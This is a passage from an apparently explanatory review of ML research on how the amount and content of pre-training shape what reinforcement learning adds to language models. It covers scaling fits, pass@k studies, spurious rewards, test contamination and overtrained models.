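Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the same formula fitted well. Their fit implies that ten times the RL compute cuts failures by 16% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 21% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which had similar earlier post-training. Parameter count alone therefore can't explain how much a model gains from RL.

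The chess experiment is more informative in this respect because Shen and colleagues varied both model size and the amount of pre-training text for each size, whereas Tan and colleagues compared finished models and varied only their size. The Qwen2.5 results therefore can't show whether a 7-billion-parameter model with much more pre-training text would gain as much from RL as a 32-billion-parameter one. The chess results suggest that extra text would help at least somewhat.

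The gains were also mostly limited to mathematics. The models improved on four maths benchmarks that weren't part of their training, from school-level word problems to competition questions. Their results on coding and science questions barely changed, and some larger models got worse at logic puzzles. A strong base model helped RL improve the skill it trained, but training on maths still didn't improve reasoning in general.

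### Do stronger models have a higher ceiling?

Neither a straight line nor a steadily falling failure rate has a ceiling. Khatri and colleagues use an S-shaped curve that does:

score − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before RL, A is the ceiling, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B controls how steep the curve is. If B is 2, which is about the value found for the paper's best recipe, the model has made 10% of its total gain at a third of C_mid and 90% at three times C_mid.

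"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" reports more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments on how performance improves with RL compute, including a 100,000 GPU-hour run on a model with 8 billion parameters. The paper also applies RL to Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token. Scout had a much higher estimated ceiling, the level at which more RL compute stops helping, and it passed the smaller model's performance with one sixth of the RL compute. The difference is large, but the comparison covers only two models, which differ in design as well as size.

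The ceiling also depends on the training method. In one test, Khatri and colleagues raised the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling from 52% to 61% just by calculating the final layer's outputs with greater numerical precision. Larger batches and longer answers also raised it. Better methods might therefore let a weak model go further than its current ceiling suggests. Khatri and colleagues cite ProRL as an example of how far small models can go. In that earlier project, a 1.5-billion-parameter model rivaled larger ones on some benchmarks after unusually long RL.

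Shen and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, but only for their 20-million-parameter chess models, because they didn't train the others for long enough to estimate a ceiling. Across ten runs with the same model size and method, the estimated ceiling ranged from 12% to 47%. Models with a lower pre-training loss generally had higher ceilings, and loss explained 90% of the variation.

In an appendix, Tan and colleagues also fitted an S-shaped curve, which estimates the most that RL could reduce each model's failures, however much data it had. For the base models, this was 7 points at 3 billion parameters, 19 at 7 billion, 25 at 14 billion, 33 at 32 billion and 31 at 72 billion. Like learning efficiency, the estimated reduction rises substantially with model size, but not beyond 32 billion parameters. However, they fitted these curves to only the first 30% of training and warn that parts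 of the formula are poorly determined.

Estimating a ceiling from the early part of a run is risky. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with the straight line and finds that both fit RL runs almost perfectly. Extrapolations were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics but less so in coding and planning. Since two curves with different long-run predictions can fit the same data, a good fit is weak evidence about the ceiling unless the run gets close to it.

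### When more pre-training stopped helping

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) found less benefit from extra pre-training. They trained more than 100 language models with 1 or 4 billion parameters through general pre-training, further pre-training mainly on mathematical text, supervised fine-tuning and RL. For the 1-billion-parameter models, more general pre-training improved the results after fine-tuning and RL up to about 80 billion tokens, and then had little effect. Some results outside mathematics got worse after 160 billion. They put the saturation point at 80 to 160 tokens per parameter, at least four times the compute-optimal amount.

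The comparison of model sizes shows how much RL added to different base models' scores on maths problems with a single answer. Every model had the same further pre-training on 50 billion tokens.

| Parameters | General pre-training tokens | Before RL | After RL | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 12.1% | 18.0% | 5.9 | 0.47 |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 12.8% | 17.5% | 4.7 | 0.37 |
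| 1 billion | 320 billion | 14.1% | 20.1% | 6.0 | 0.43 |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 11.3% | 15.7% | 4.4 | 0.38 |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 22.0% | 27.8% | 5.8 | 0.31 |

RL raised every model's score by 4 to 6 points, although the best model started with nearly twice the score of the others. In log-odds, the best model gained the least. It seems to keep its initial lead after RL, but there is no sign that a stronger base model learns faster.

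More parameters also don't guarantee a better base model. The models in the table's third and fourth rows used the same amount of general pre-training compute, and the smaller one did better both before and after RL. With 80 billion tokens each, the smaller model was also slightly ahead, but doubling the text to 160 billion tokens nearly doubled the larger model's score before RL. Qi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a larger model needs enough text before its size becomes useful. The change is very abrupt for one doubling, so some of it could be chance variation between training runs.

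Shen and colleagues argue that their law is compatible with this kind of saturation. If the score after RL depends on pre-training loss, and extra text reduces the loss by less and less, then the score should also improve by less and less. That explains the plateau, but not the roughly equal gains from RL. Unlike Shen and colleagues, Qi and colleagues gave every model the same, fairly small amount of RL. A difference in slope of the size found in chess would also be hard to see in a handful of runs.

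The later training stages had a clearer effect on the gain from RL. The gain grew with the amount of mathematical text in the further pre-training, and without any such text, RL made some results worse than fine-tuning alone. More supervised fine-tuning reduced the gain. Improving the base model can therefore help RL, but a model can also start RL with a higher score because fine-tuning has already taught it much of what RL would have.

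### What thousands of released models achieved

Controlled experiments cover few models, but *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collects the scores developers have achieved in practice with about 7,000 models. For each amount of pre-training compute, it estimates an attainable score, which only about 2% of post-trained models exceed. This score follows an S-shaped curve as compute increases.

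At 10²⁴ FLOP, about the compute of Olmo 3's main pre-training run, the attainable score was 83% on an instruction-following test, 54% on the hardest problems in the maths benchmark MATH, and 56% on MMLU-Pro, which mainly tests knowledge. The researchers fitted curves relating attainable score to compute using models from one period, then checked them against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models above the curve was within 2 percentage points of the expected share. The average error across all six was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a single fixed score that ignored compute.

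Mathematics was the main exception, because the attainable score kept rising. Among newer models, it rose mostly for those with a lot of pre-training compute and hardly at all for those with little. If better post-training caused the rise, it helped strong base models most, as it would if pre-training and post-training were complements. But developers also improved their pre-training data over the same period, and the study can't separate the effect of better data from that of better post-training.

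Post-training seems to matter much less for knowledge. Base models were already close to the attainable score on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and instruction following. A separate estimate based on model size shows the same contrast. By the end of the period, the attainable score for models with 13 billion parameters was 94% on the hard maths problems but only 52% on MMLU-Pro. But these small models, like Olmo 3, may have had a lot of pre-training.

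All of this evidence comes from models that developers chose to build, and they may put more effort into post-training their largest ones, which would make pre-training look more important than it is. The scores also reflect every kind of post-training, including distillation from stronger models, so they are better evidence of how capable a base model can become than of how much RL adds.

### Which kinds of dependence the results show

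These studies bear on all four ways in which post-training could depend on a base model:

| Kind of dependence | Main evidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A higher start that lasts | Similar RL gains from unequal starting scores in Qi and colleagues | Few models and little RL |
| A larger gain per unit of RL | Steeper slopes in Shen and colleagues and higher efficiency in Tan and colleagues | May partly reflect higher ceilings |
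| A threshold | RL sometimes did harm without mathematical pre-training in Qi and colleagues | Could depend on the type of text, not the amount |
| A higher ceiling | Larger model in Khatri and colleagues; longer pre-training in Shen and colleagues | Few runs long enough to measure it |

The evidence for a lasting head start is the most consistent, since better base models almost always finished ahead. There is also good evidence that they gain more from RL on problems they can't yet solve reliably, but it's harder to say whether they learn faster or just have more left to gain. Shen and colleagues show that the slope of an S-shaped curve at any point is proportional to the share of the total gain the model has already made, multiplied by the gain still to come. Suppose two models are halfway to their ceilings, one with a total gain of 20 points and the other with 40. If their curves are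 otherwise the same, the second has twice the slope at that point, only because its ceiling is higher.

None of the experiments showed a sharp threshold in the amount of pre-training, but their design made one unlikely. Shen and colleagues took 70% of their RL puzzles from the two easiest of five levels, and Tan and colleagues ordered their problems from easy to hard. A weak model could therefore earn some rewards early and learn from them. If every problem had been hard, the weakest models might have learned nothing.

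## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or draw out those already there?

Better base models usually finish ahead after RL, and this has two possible explanations. RL may only make a base model's better answers more frequent. Pre-training would then limit what RL can achieve, and raising that limit would require a better base model. Alternatively, RL may create abilities that the base model lacked, in which case the limit could rise without more pre-training.

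*Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that RL draws out abilities a model already has. Developers once fine-tuned models on as many as 14 million maths examples, whereas RL now reaches much higher scores with a few thousand problems. So little training seems unlikely to teach a model mathematics, which suggests that the ability came from pre-training. A more direct test is to compare the problems a model can solve before and after RL.

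### Giving the base model more attempts

If RL adds abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the original can't solve however often it tries. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. For mathematics, they compared four models before and after RL: Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They also tested coding and problems with images, using starting models that had already had some post-training.

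The RL-trained models did much better than the base models on the first attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

An example with invented numbers shows how RL can make a model much better at pass@1 but worse at pass@128. Suppose half the problems in a test are familiar and half are unusual. On each attempt, the base model solves a familiar problem 20% of the time and an unusual one 2% of the time. RL raises the rate on familiar problems to 80% but lowers the rate on unusual ones to 0.1%, because the model now nearly always uses the approach that works on familiar problems.

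| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model's pass@k | RL-trained model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 40% |
| 8 | 49% | 50% |
| 16 | 62% | 51% |
| 128 | 96% | 56% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

The curves cross between 8 and 16 attempts. The last row shows that the RL-trained model can still solve the unusual problems, but only with far more attempts than anyone is likely to run.

Yue and colleagues also did their own RL runs, in which they could follow both measures during training. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

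| RL steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 65.3% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 64.3% | 63.9% |

After 150 steps, pass@1 on new problems had more than doubled, while pass@256 had hardly changed. Six RL algorithms gave similar results, with pass@256 between 67.0% and 69.7% on new problems, so it is safer to say that the base model matched the RL-trained models at this stage than that it beat them.

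Most of the decline in pass@256 came later, when the model was improving much faster on its training problems than on new ones. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps amount to about 29 passes through the same 2,000 problems. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from too much repetition and might not occur with a larger set of problems.

The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for school students, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems, and the RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23. In a sample of coding problems, the RL-trained model solved 20, including one that its base model missed.

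Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base model could have produced the RL-trained model's answers. The base model assigned those answers about as much probability as the more likely of its own. But they ran this check on only two problems, so it provides little support for their claim that all the reasoning was already in the base model.

### Are these abilities or lucky guesses?

With enough attempts, a model can find the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would solve about 19 out of 30 problems. On its own, the base model's 23 is therefore weak evidence of ability.

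Yue and colleagues tried to rule this out by removing AIME problems that the model occasionally got right without any reasoning. On the remaining 18, the base model still overtook the RL-trained one. They then read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in under 5% of attempts. The base model solved seven of these. It gave at least one answer with valid reasoning for five, and a sixth was unclear. The RL-trained model solved six and gave valid reasoning for four. On GSM8K's school-level word problems, the base model gave valid reasoning for 24 of 25 and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25.

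Their standard for valid reasoning seems fairly generous. They print two of the base model's AIME solutions as examples of correct reasoning, but one of these reaches the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out. The model sets up the correct equation, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then uses 805 where it should have 905. The solution is better than a guess because the method is right, but it isn't sound.

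The coding results answer the objection better. A program has to pass a whole set of tests, which is almost impossible by chance, and the original models still caught up with the RL-trained ones after many attempts. Lucky guesses therefore can't explain the whole pattern, though they probably inflate some of the maths scores.

### Would longer training change the result?

The RL runs that Yue and colleagues studied were fairly short, so they don't show whether models trained for much longer would eventually surpass the base model. The main evidence that they could comes from ProRL, which gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model unusually long RL training. ProRL concluded that this training extended what the model could solve on tasks it initially did poorly on, particularly a type of puzzle made of letters on a grid.

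The length of training probably matters, because RL trains the model on its own current attempts, and these change as training goes on. Suppose a problem needs two unusual steps, each of which the base model takes 1% of the time. It will take both only about once in 10,000 attempts. If easier problems first teach the model to take one of the steps reliably, it will solve the harder problem about once in 100 attempts, often enough for it to learn the other step through RL. After many rounds of this, the model could write solutions that the base model would almost never produce.

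This argument holds only if training includes problems that reward the intermediate steps. Long training on a fixed set of problems that the model either already solves or always fails could just make the model more repetitive.

### Combining old skills into new ones

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that Yue and colleagues found no new abilities because they used problems the base model could already solve with enough attempts. On such problems, they argue, RL is unlikely to teach anything new. To test this, Yuan, Chen and colleagues made up a task that no model could have seen in pre-training. It uses 25 functions with meaningless names, each of which changes a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels.

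An 8-billion-parameter Llama model first learned each function individually through fine-tuning. It then trained with RL on problems that apply two functions in a row, with a reward only for the correct final string. The test problems combined functions that had not appeared in the RL problems.

RL on problems with no more than two functions in a row raised accuracy on problems with three from 5% to about 30%, and on problems with four from 1% to 15%. RL on single functions left both scores near zero. After fine-tuning on its own correct answers to the two-function problems, the model scored only 15% on new two-function problems, compared with 64% after RL.

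On hard problems, the pass@k results were the reverse of those in mathematics. With five functions, the RL-trained model's lead grew from 4 points on the first attempt to about 25 points after roughly a thousand. With one or two functions, the lead shrank with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues found. Averaging scores across easy and hard problems could therefore obscure a new skill.

However, the comparison is with the model after fine-tuning, which may have caused some of the model's failures. The model had just trained on about 116,000 examples that each contained a single function. In more than half of its failures on three-function problems, it ignored the combination, as we might expect after that training. Llama had probably seen many nested functions in computer code during pre-training, so RL may have partly restored an ability that fine-tuning had suppressed.

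Other experiments have had less success with combinations. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that RL on separate maths skills greatly improved each skill but usually didn't enable models to combine them. Yuan and colleagues suggest this is because *OMEGA*'s training never rewarded combinations. That can't explain the results of *Select and Improve* (2026), which used chains of algebra problems where each answer feeds into the next. RL on chains of three to five problems helped if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Otherwise it didn't help, even though the model could do each step.

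RL also can't combine skills that a model doesn't have. Yuan and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. RL on the string task alone raised accuracy on three-number problems from about 17% to 35% for a model that had already learned simple Countdown problems. A model that hadn't learned them failed completely after the same RL. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a stricter condition from experiments that varied pre-training: RL built new strategies only if pre-training had already organised the basic operations into procedures, not merely exposed the model to them.

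### From no successes to nearly all

The most dramatic evidence for new abilities comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Models had to write the factories in a programming language the researchers had invented, so the pre-training data couldn't have included any solutions.

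On one family of these puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems. Those 12,800 failures suggest an average success rate below about 1 in 4,000. Ordinary RL made no progress because no attempt earned a reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program handled correctly, which improved the programs, but fewer than 1% passed every test.

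From there, they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose abruptly. The final model solved essentially every test problem.

Each training step included 768 attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, fewer than one would succeed on average, whereas at 1% nearly eight would. More successes give RL more to learn from, which leads to still more successes, so we should expect slow progress followed by a rapid rise even if the model had no sudden insight. The important result is that the model went from practically no chance of success to near-certainty, and a thousand attempts from the original model would have been a poor guide to what RL could achieve.

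This success depended heavily on the training setup. Another test replaced partial credit with practice on easier puzzles. Practice on recognising patterns in the tape led to almost complete success on the target puzzles, which also involve patterns, but practice on equally difficult puzzles that treat the colours as numbers did not. On a harder family of puzzles, the model never solved a single problem, even with partial credit.

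Sun and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls. After RL on problems with separate features, such as gravity or a moving container, it solved 60 to 70% of problems with certain new combinations of those features, up from almost none. It still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of solution. RL seems able to take a model well beyond its earlier abilities, provided the model can reach the new ability through a series of smaller improvements.

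### What RL did to individual chess moves

Shen and colleagues could examine this process in detail in their chess experiments because a chess position has a limited number of legal moves and each puzzle has one correct move at every step. They calculated the probability of every move before and after RL by averaging over 128 samples of the model's reasoning. The detailed analysis uses a model with 50 million parameters.

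They first tested whether RL only sharpens existing preferences. In that case, a single formula should describe the change in every position:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^α, with α greater than 1

For example, if α is 2, three moves with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% end up at 78%, 20% and 2%. The most likely move gains probability, but the order of the moves never changes. After 750 steps of RL, the best single value of α was 1.35, so the model's probabilities had become more concentrated on average. But with that single value, the formula accounted for only 17% of the difference between the old and new probabilities. Even with a separate α for each position, it typically accounted for about half.

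The rest of the change depended on puzzle difficulty. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move with a probability under 5% into the top three, which sharpening alone cannot do. On those puzzles it also more often strengthened the model's most probable wrong move while the correct one stayed outside the top three.

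One difficult puzzle shows both effects. The base model gave about 95% of the probability to a wrong move and almost none to the correct one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, though the correct one was still unlikely. RL then made the correct move the most likely, but another wrong move kept a substantial probability.

This puzzle also shows why the starting point matters. Shen and colleagues measured what RL changed relative to the fine-tuned model, but fine-tuning had already lowered the probability of the moves the model used to favour. This gave RL a wider range of moves to try, so fine-tuning may partly explain how the model found unlikely moves.

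A probability under 5% can also be high by the standards of Yue and colleagues. A move with a 4% chance appears at least once in 128 attempts more than 99% of the time, so they would say the model could already find it. But if a puzzle needs three such moves in a row, and the chances are independent, the model will solve it only about once in 16,000 attempts. By making each move more likely, RL could turn a puzzle the model almost never solves into one it solves regularly. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on whether we look at single steps or whole solutions.

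RL did little to widen the range of puzzles that the chess models could solve. It improved pass@1 throughout, but it substantially improved pass@16 only for the smallest model, which has 20 million parameters. For the larger models, pass@16 stayed almost flat and sometimes fell slightly, and using the same compute for more pre-training often improved it more. Shen and colleagues attribute this to RL's mixed effects on hard puzzles, where it helps the models find new correct moves but also reinforces some of their mistakes.

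After RL, the models' written reasoning also included more alternative moves, and better ones, but extended no further ahead. After 1,000 steps, even the 50-million-parameter model's reasoning rarely included a complete line of four correct moves.

### What each view implies for pre-training

If Yue and colleagues are right, the base model limits what RL can achieve, but current methods are far from that limit. The RL-trained models in their experiments solved 24 to 28% of new competition problems on the first attempt, while the base model solved 69% with 256 attempts. Developers could therefore make a lot of progress by improving RL on the base models they already have. Once they had closed that gap, they would need more pre-training or distillation from a stronger model. In the same study, distillation raised the share of problems solved at every number of attempts tested.

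On this view, pre-training and RL are complements on hard problems. If RL can raise a 2% success rate to 80%, pre-training that raises the rate from near zero to 2% becomes far more valuable.

If RL can build new abilities from old ones, a developer whose model already has the necessary skills could sometimes extend them with more RL on well-chosen problems instead of pre-training a larger model. Pre-training would still be valuable for supplying those skills, particularly where it is hard to design a series of problems that leads from what the model can do to what it should learn.

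The experiments partly support both views. On ordinary maths and coding benchmarks, RL mainly made models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach. The clearest new abilities appeared on artificial tasks, where researchers could control which skills the model started with and often gave it a way to work up to harder problems. Yue and colleagues suggest that larger-scale RL, or RL on tasks where the model acts repeatedly and learns from the results, might overcome the limits they found. Their largest model had 32 billion parameters, and the models that gained new abilities in the string and factory tasks had 8 billion and 4 billion respectively. It is therefore uncertain how far either result applies to much larger models trained with much longer RL.

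## Is it the amount of pre-training that matters, or its content?

If RL mostly works with what pre-training supplied, the kind of text a model was trained on should matter as well as the amount. Several experiments suggest that pre-training compute is a poor guide to how a model will respond to RL, because a token of spam adds as much to it as a token of worked algebra. In one, a few million well-chosen tokens made up for a gap of trillions of tokens.

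### Two small models with different habits

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used identical RL to train two base models with about 3 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2, on the number game Countdown. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

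The researchers looked for four habits in the models' reasoning: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before any RL, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. It also showed them more often than a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which rarely backtracked. The larger Llama had roughly 20 times as much pre-training compute as the small Qwen, based on the developers' figures of about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 and 18 trillion for Qwen2.5.

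Gandhi and colleagues tested whether the habits caused the difference by fine-tuning the small Llama on Countdown solutions that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display those habits. With the same RL, Llama then matched Qwen. It did just as well when all the example solutions were wrong, so it hadn't simply learned the answers. Examples with empty or meaningless reasoning left it at 30 to 35%.

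A second experiment used more general text. The researchers sorted mathematical web pages by whether they contained the four habits, then had a larger Qwen model rewrite both groups in the same format. Each set contained 8.3 million tokens. Llama caught up with Qwen after training on the pages with the habits, but improved little after training on the pages without them.

The second experiment is more informative. Qwen2.5 was pre-trained on about twice as much text as Llama 3.2, for which Meta reports up to 9 trillion tokens, so the original gap could have come from the amount. But the 8.3 million tokens in the second experiment are about a millionth of what Llama had already been trained on, and the comparison set was the same size, so only the content can explain why one set worked and the other didn't.

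Countdown rewards trial and error, so these habits are probably less valuable in many other tasks. Llama must also have known enough arithmetic to benefit from them, which it had learned from its original 9 trillion tokens.

### Adding mathematical text before RL

In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found the same split between the two models in mathematics. After RL on a small set of maths problems, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 improved on a wide range of tests, while Llama 3.2 barely improved and got worse on some. Llama tended to give a final answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the length limit.

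They tried to fix this by giving Llama extra midtraining before RL. With the budget fixed at 20 billion tokens, the choice of text made a large difference. One collection of mathematical web pages, MegaMath-Web-Pro, greatly improved Llama's results after RL, while another, FineMath-4plus, helped only slightly and didn't stop the repetition.

The amount of good text mattered too. Wang and colleagues took versions of Llama after 20, 70 and 100 billion tokens of a longer midtraining run and gave each the same RL. The 70- and 100-billion-token versions had similar scores before RL, but the 100-billion-token version did better afterwards. Ordinary tests of a base model can therefore miss differences that affect how well it does after RL.

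For the final models, the researchers trained Llama on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text, and then trained three versions on another 20 billion tokens each, with long worked reasoning, short reasoning, or both. After RL, the long-reasoning version performed about as well as Qwen2.5. Before RL, it had been the weakest of the three, averaging 23.5% on four maths tests, against 25.5% for the short-reasoning version and 27.3% for the version trained on both. The extra text for each version amounted to about 2.4% of Llama's original training text.

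Controlled training runs also separate the effect of content from that of amount. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on maths problems after 160 billion tokens of general pre-training, and it solved 6% of a set of school-level word problems. When they trained it on 50 billion more tokens before fine-tuning, 42 billion of them mathematical, it solved 21%. Extra general text had little effect beyond about 80 billion tokens, as we saw.

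However, general text still mattered when the model had been trained on little of it. With the same 50 billion extra tokens, increasing general pre-training from 20 to 80 billion tokens raised the fine-tuned model's maths score from 8% to 15%. Both scores use the model's most common answer out of 16 attempts at each question.

### Why did random rewards help Qwen?

The oddest evidence that content matters comes from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and five rewards. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

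| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

For the wrong-answer reward, the researchers kept only the problems where the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded it for giving that answer. Some of these answers may have been close to correct, so the reasoning behind them could still be worth reinforcing. Rewarding answers by coin toss, which gives no information about whether they are correct, still produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. On Llama and OLMo 2 models, the uninformative rewards mostly had no effect or lowered performance.

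Shao and colleagues attribute much of Qwen's gain to its habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before RL, 65% of its answers contained code, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. It got 61% of these answers right, compared with 28% of those without code. Training with random rewards raised the share containing code to as much as 96%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that increase would have added about 10 points, roughly half the gain.

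A prompt could produce much of the same gain. When the researchers made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every answer by saying it would use Python, its score rose by 15 points without further training. The same opening cut the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama from 36.8% to 15.2%. Using Python helps only if the model learned to do it well in pre-training.

Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits because GRPO uses clipping. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so without clipping, random rewards should push each kind of answer up as often as down. With clipping, the algorithm stops pushing a token's probability further in one direction once it has moved by a set proportion. If the limit is 20%, a token that starts at a probability of 5% stops at 6%, while one that starts at 90% can rise to 100%. Clipping therefore restrains rare choices more than common ones, and the model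 drifts towards what it already does. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer helped reliably, and individual runs got better or worse by chance.

### Had Qwen seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offer a simpler explanation, that Qwen had memorised many of the problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. On a benchmark released in 2025, after Qwen2.5, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem.

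Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding every wrong answer quickly made the model worse. They conclude that test contamination, rather than Qwen's mathematical ability, explains the earlier gains from random or incorrect rewards.

That conclusion goes a little too far because, besides being new, long arithmetic leaves little choice of method, unlike competition mathematics. A model that had learned to choose better methods might therefore show no improvement on it. Comparing AIME competition problems from different years is fairer. In Shao and colleagues' own results, random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 problems, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 problems, written after Qwen's training, rewards not based on the correct answer changed the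 score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. So most of the benefit of these rewards disappeared on new problems, but perhaps not all of it.

Some of the gain may also come from a low starting score. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen-Math is highly sensitive to prompt format, and Shao and colleagues found that even meaningless placeholder text could raise its initial score. According to Wu and colleagues, much of the apparent improvement only brought the model back to its score without the official chat format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model said to reason better should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples.

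Researchers haven't settled the question. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation explanation, arguing that this kind of training makes Qwen retrieve stored answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes a third position, that clipping has too little effect to matter and that strong models from other families benefit too. The review considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that two versions of OLMo 2 changed by different amounts when trained on identical attempts with random rewards, so the starting model matters even within one family.

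Under either of the first two explanations, the cause is specific content in Qwen's pre-training text, either code-style solutions or the test problems themselves. A large gain from RL on Qwen may therefore be weak evidence of what RL taught it. This weakens some of the evidence that larger models gain more from RL, since Tan and colleagues relied mainly on Qwen2.5 and larger models may well memorise more. But their formula also fitted Llama 3. The chess experiments avoid the problem because Shen and colleagues removed the test positions from the training games.

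### When more text makes a model harder to fine-tune

More pre-training can also make a model worse after post-training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, from different points in its pre-training and gave each the same instruction tuning. The base model kept improving with more pre-training. But after tuning, the version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, by 3% on a test of following instructions and 2% on a set of science questions. Overall, it did about as well as a version pre-trained on 1.5 trillion.

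Their explanation is that longer pre-training makes a model's parameters more sensitive to change. They tested this on models with 15 to 90 million parameters by adding random noise to the parameters and measuring how much worse the models became at predicting ordinary web text. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer the model had been pre-trained, and so did fine-tuning with a fixed step size. Smaller steps limited the damage but could stop the model from learning the new task.

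An invented example shows how this produces a turning point. Suppose three successive doublings of the pre-training text improve a base model by 4, 2 and 1 points, while the damage from fine-tuning grows by 1, 1.5 and 2 points. The fine-tuned model then gains 3 points from the first doubling and 0.5 from the second, but loses 1 point from the third, even though the base model improves each time.

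The findings of Springer and colleagues seem to conflict with those of Shen and colleagues, perhaps because the two studies cover very different amounts of pre-training. Shen and colleagues found that RL works better on models with more pre-training text, but their mathematics model was trained on at most about 200 tokens per parameter. In Springer and colleagues' study, OLMo-1B got worse only after about 2,500 tokens per parameter. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo showed no decline at 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter.

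The studies also measure different abilities. Much of the loss in OLMo-1B was in general abilities that the instruction data didn't cover, whereas Shen and colleagues measured progress on the skill they were training. A model can learn a new skill faster and still lose more of its other abilities. RL may also change a model less than fine-tuning does, since it trains on the model's own answers, but Springer and colleagues left RL to future work.

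*Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* derives a similar distinction mathematically. In its framework, a large amount of supervised fine-tuning can weaken what the model learned in pre-training, while more RL data keeps improving the model as long as the tasks aren't too hard.

The evidence on RL in heavily overtrained models is mixed. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of extra general text levelled off much earlier, even with RL. But the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which responded so well to RL in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, was trained on about 6,000 tokens per parameter, more than twice as many as OLMo-1B. A high ratio evidently doesn't prevent large gains from RL, though it might have made Qwen more prone to forgetting, which that experiment didn't measure.

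### Learning from a stronger model

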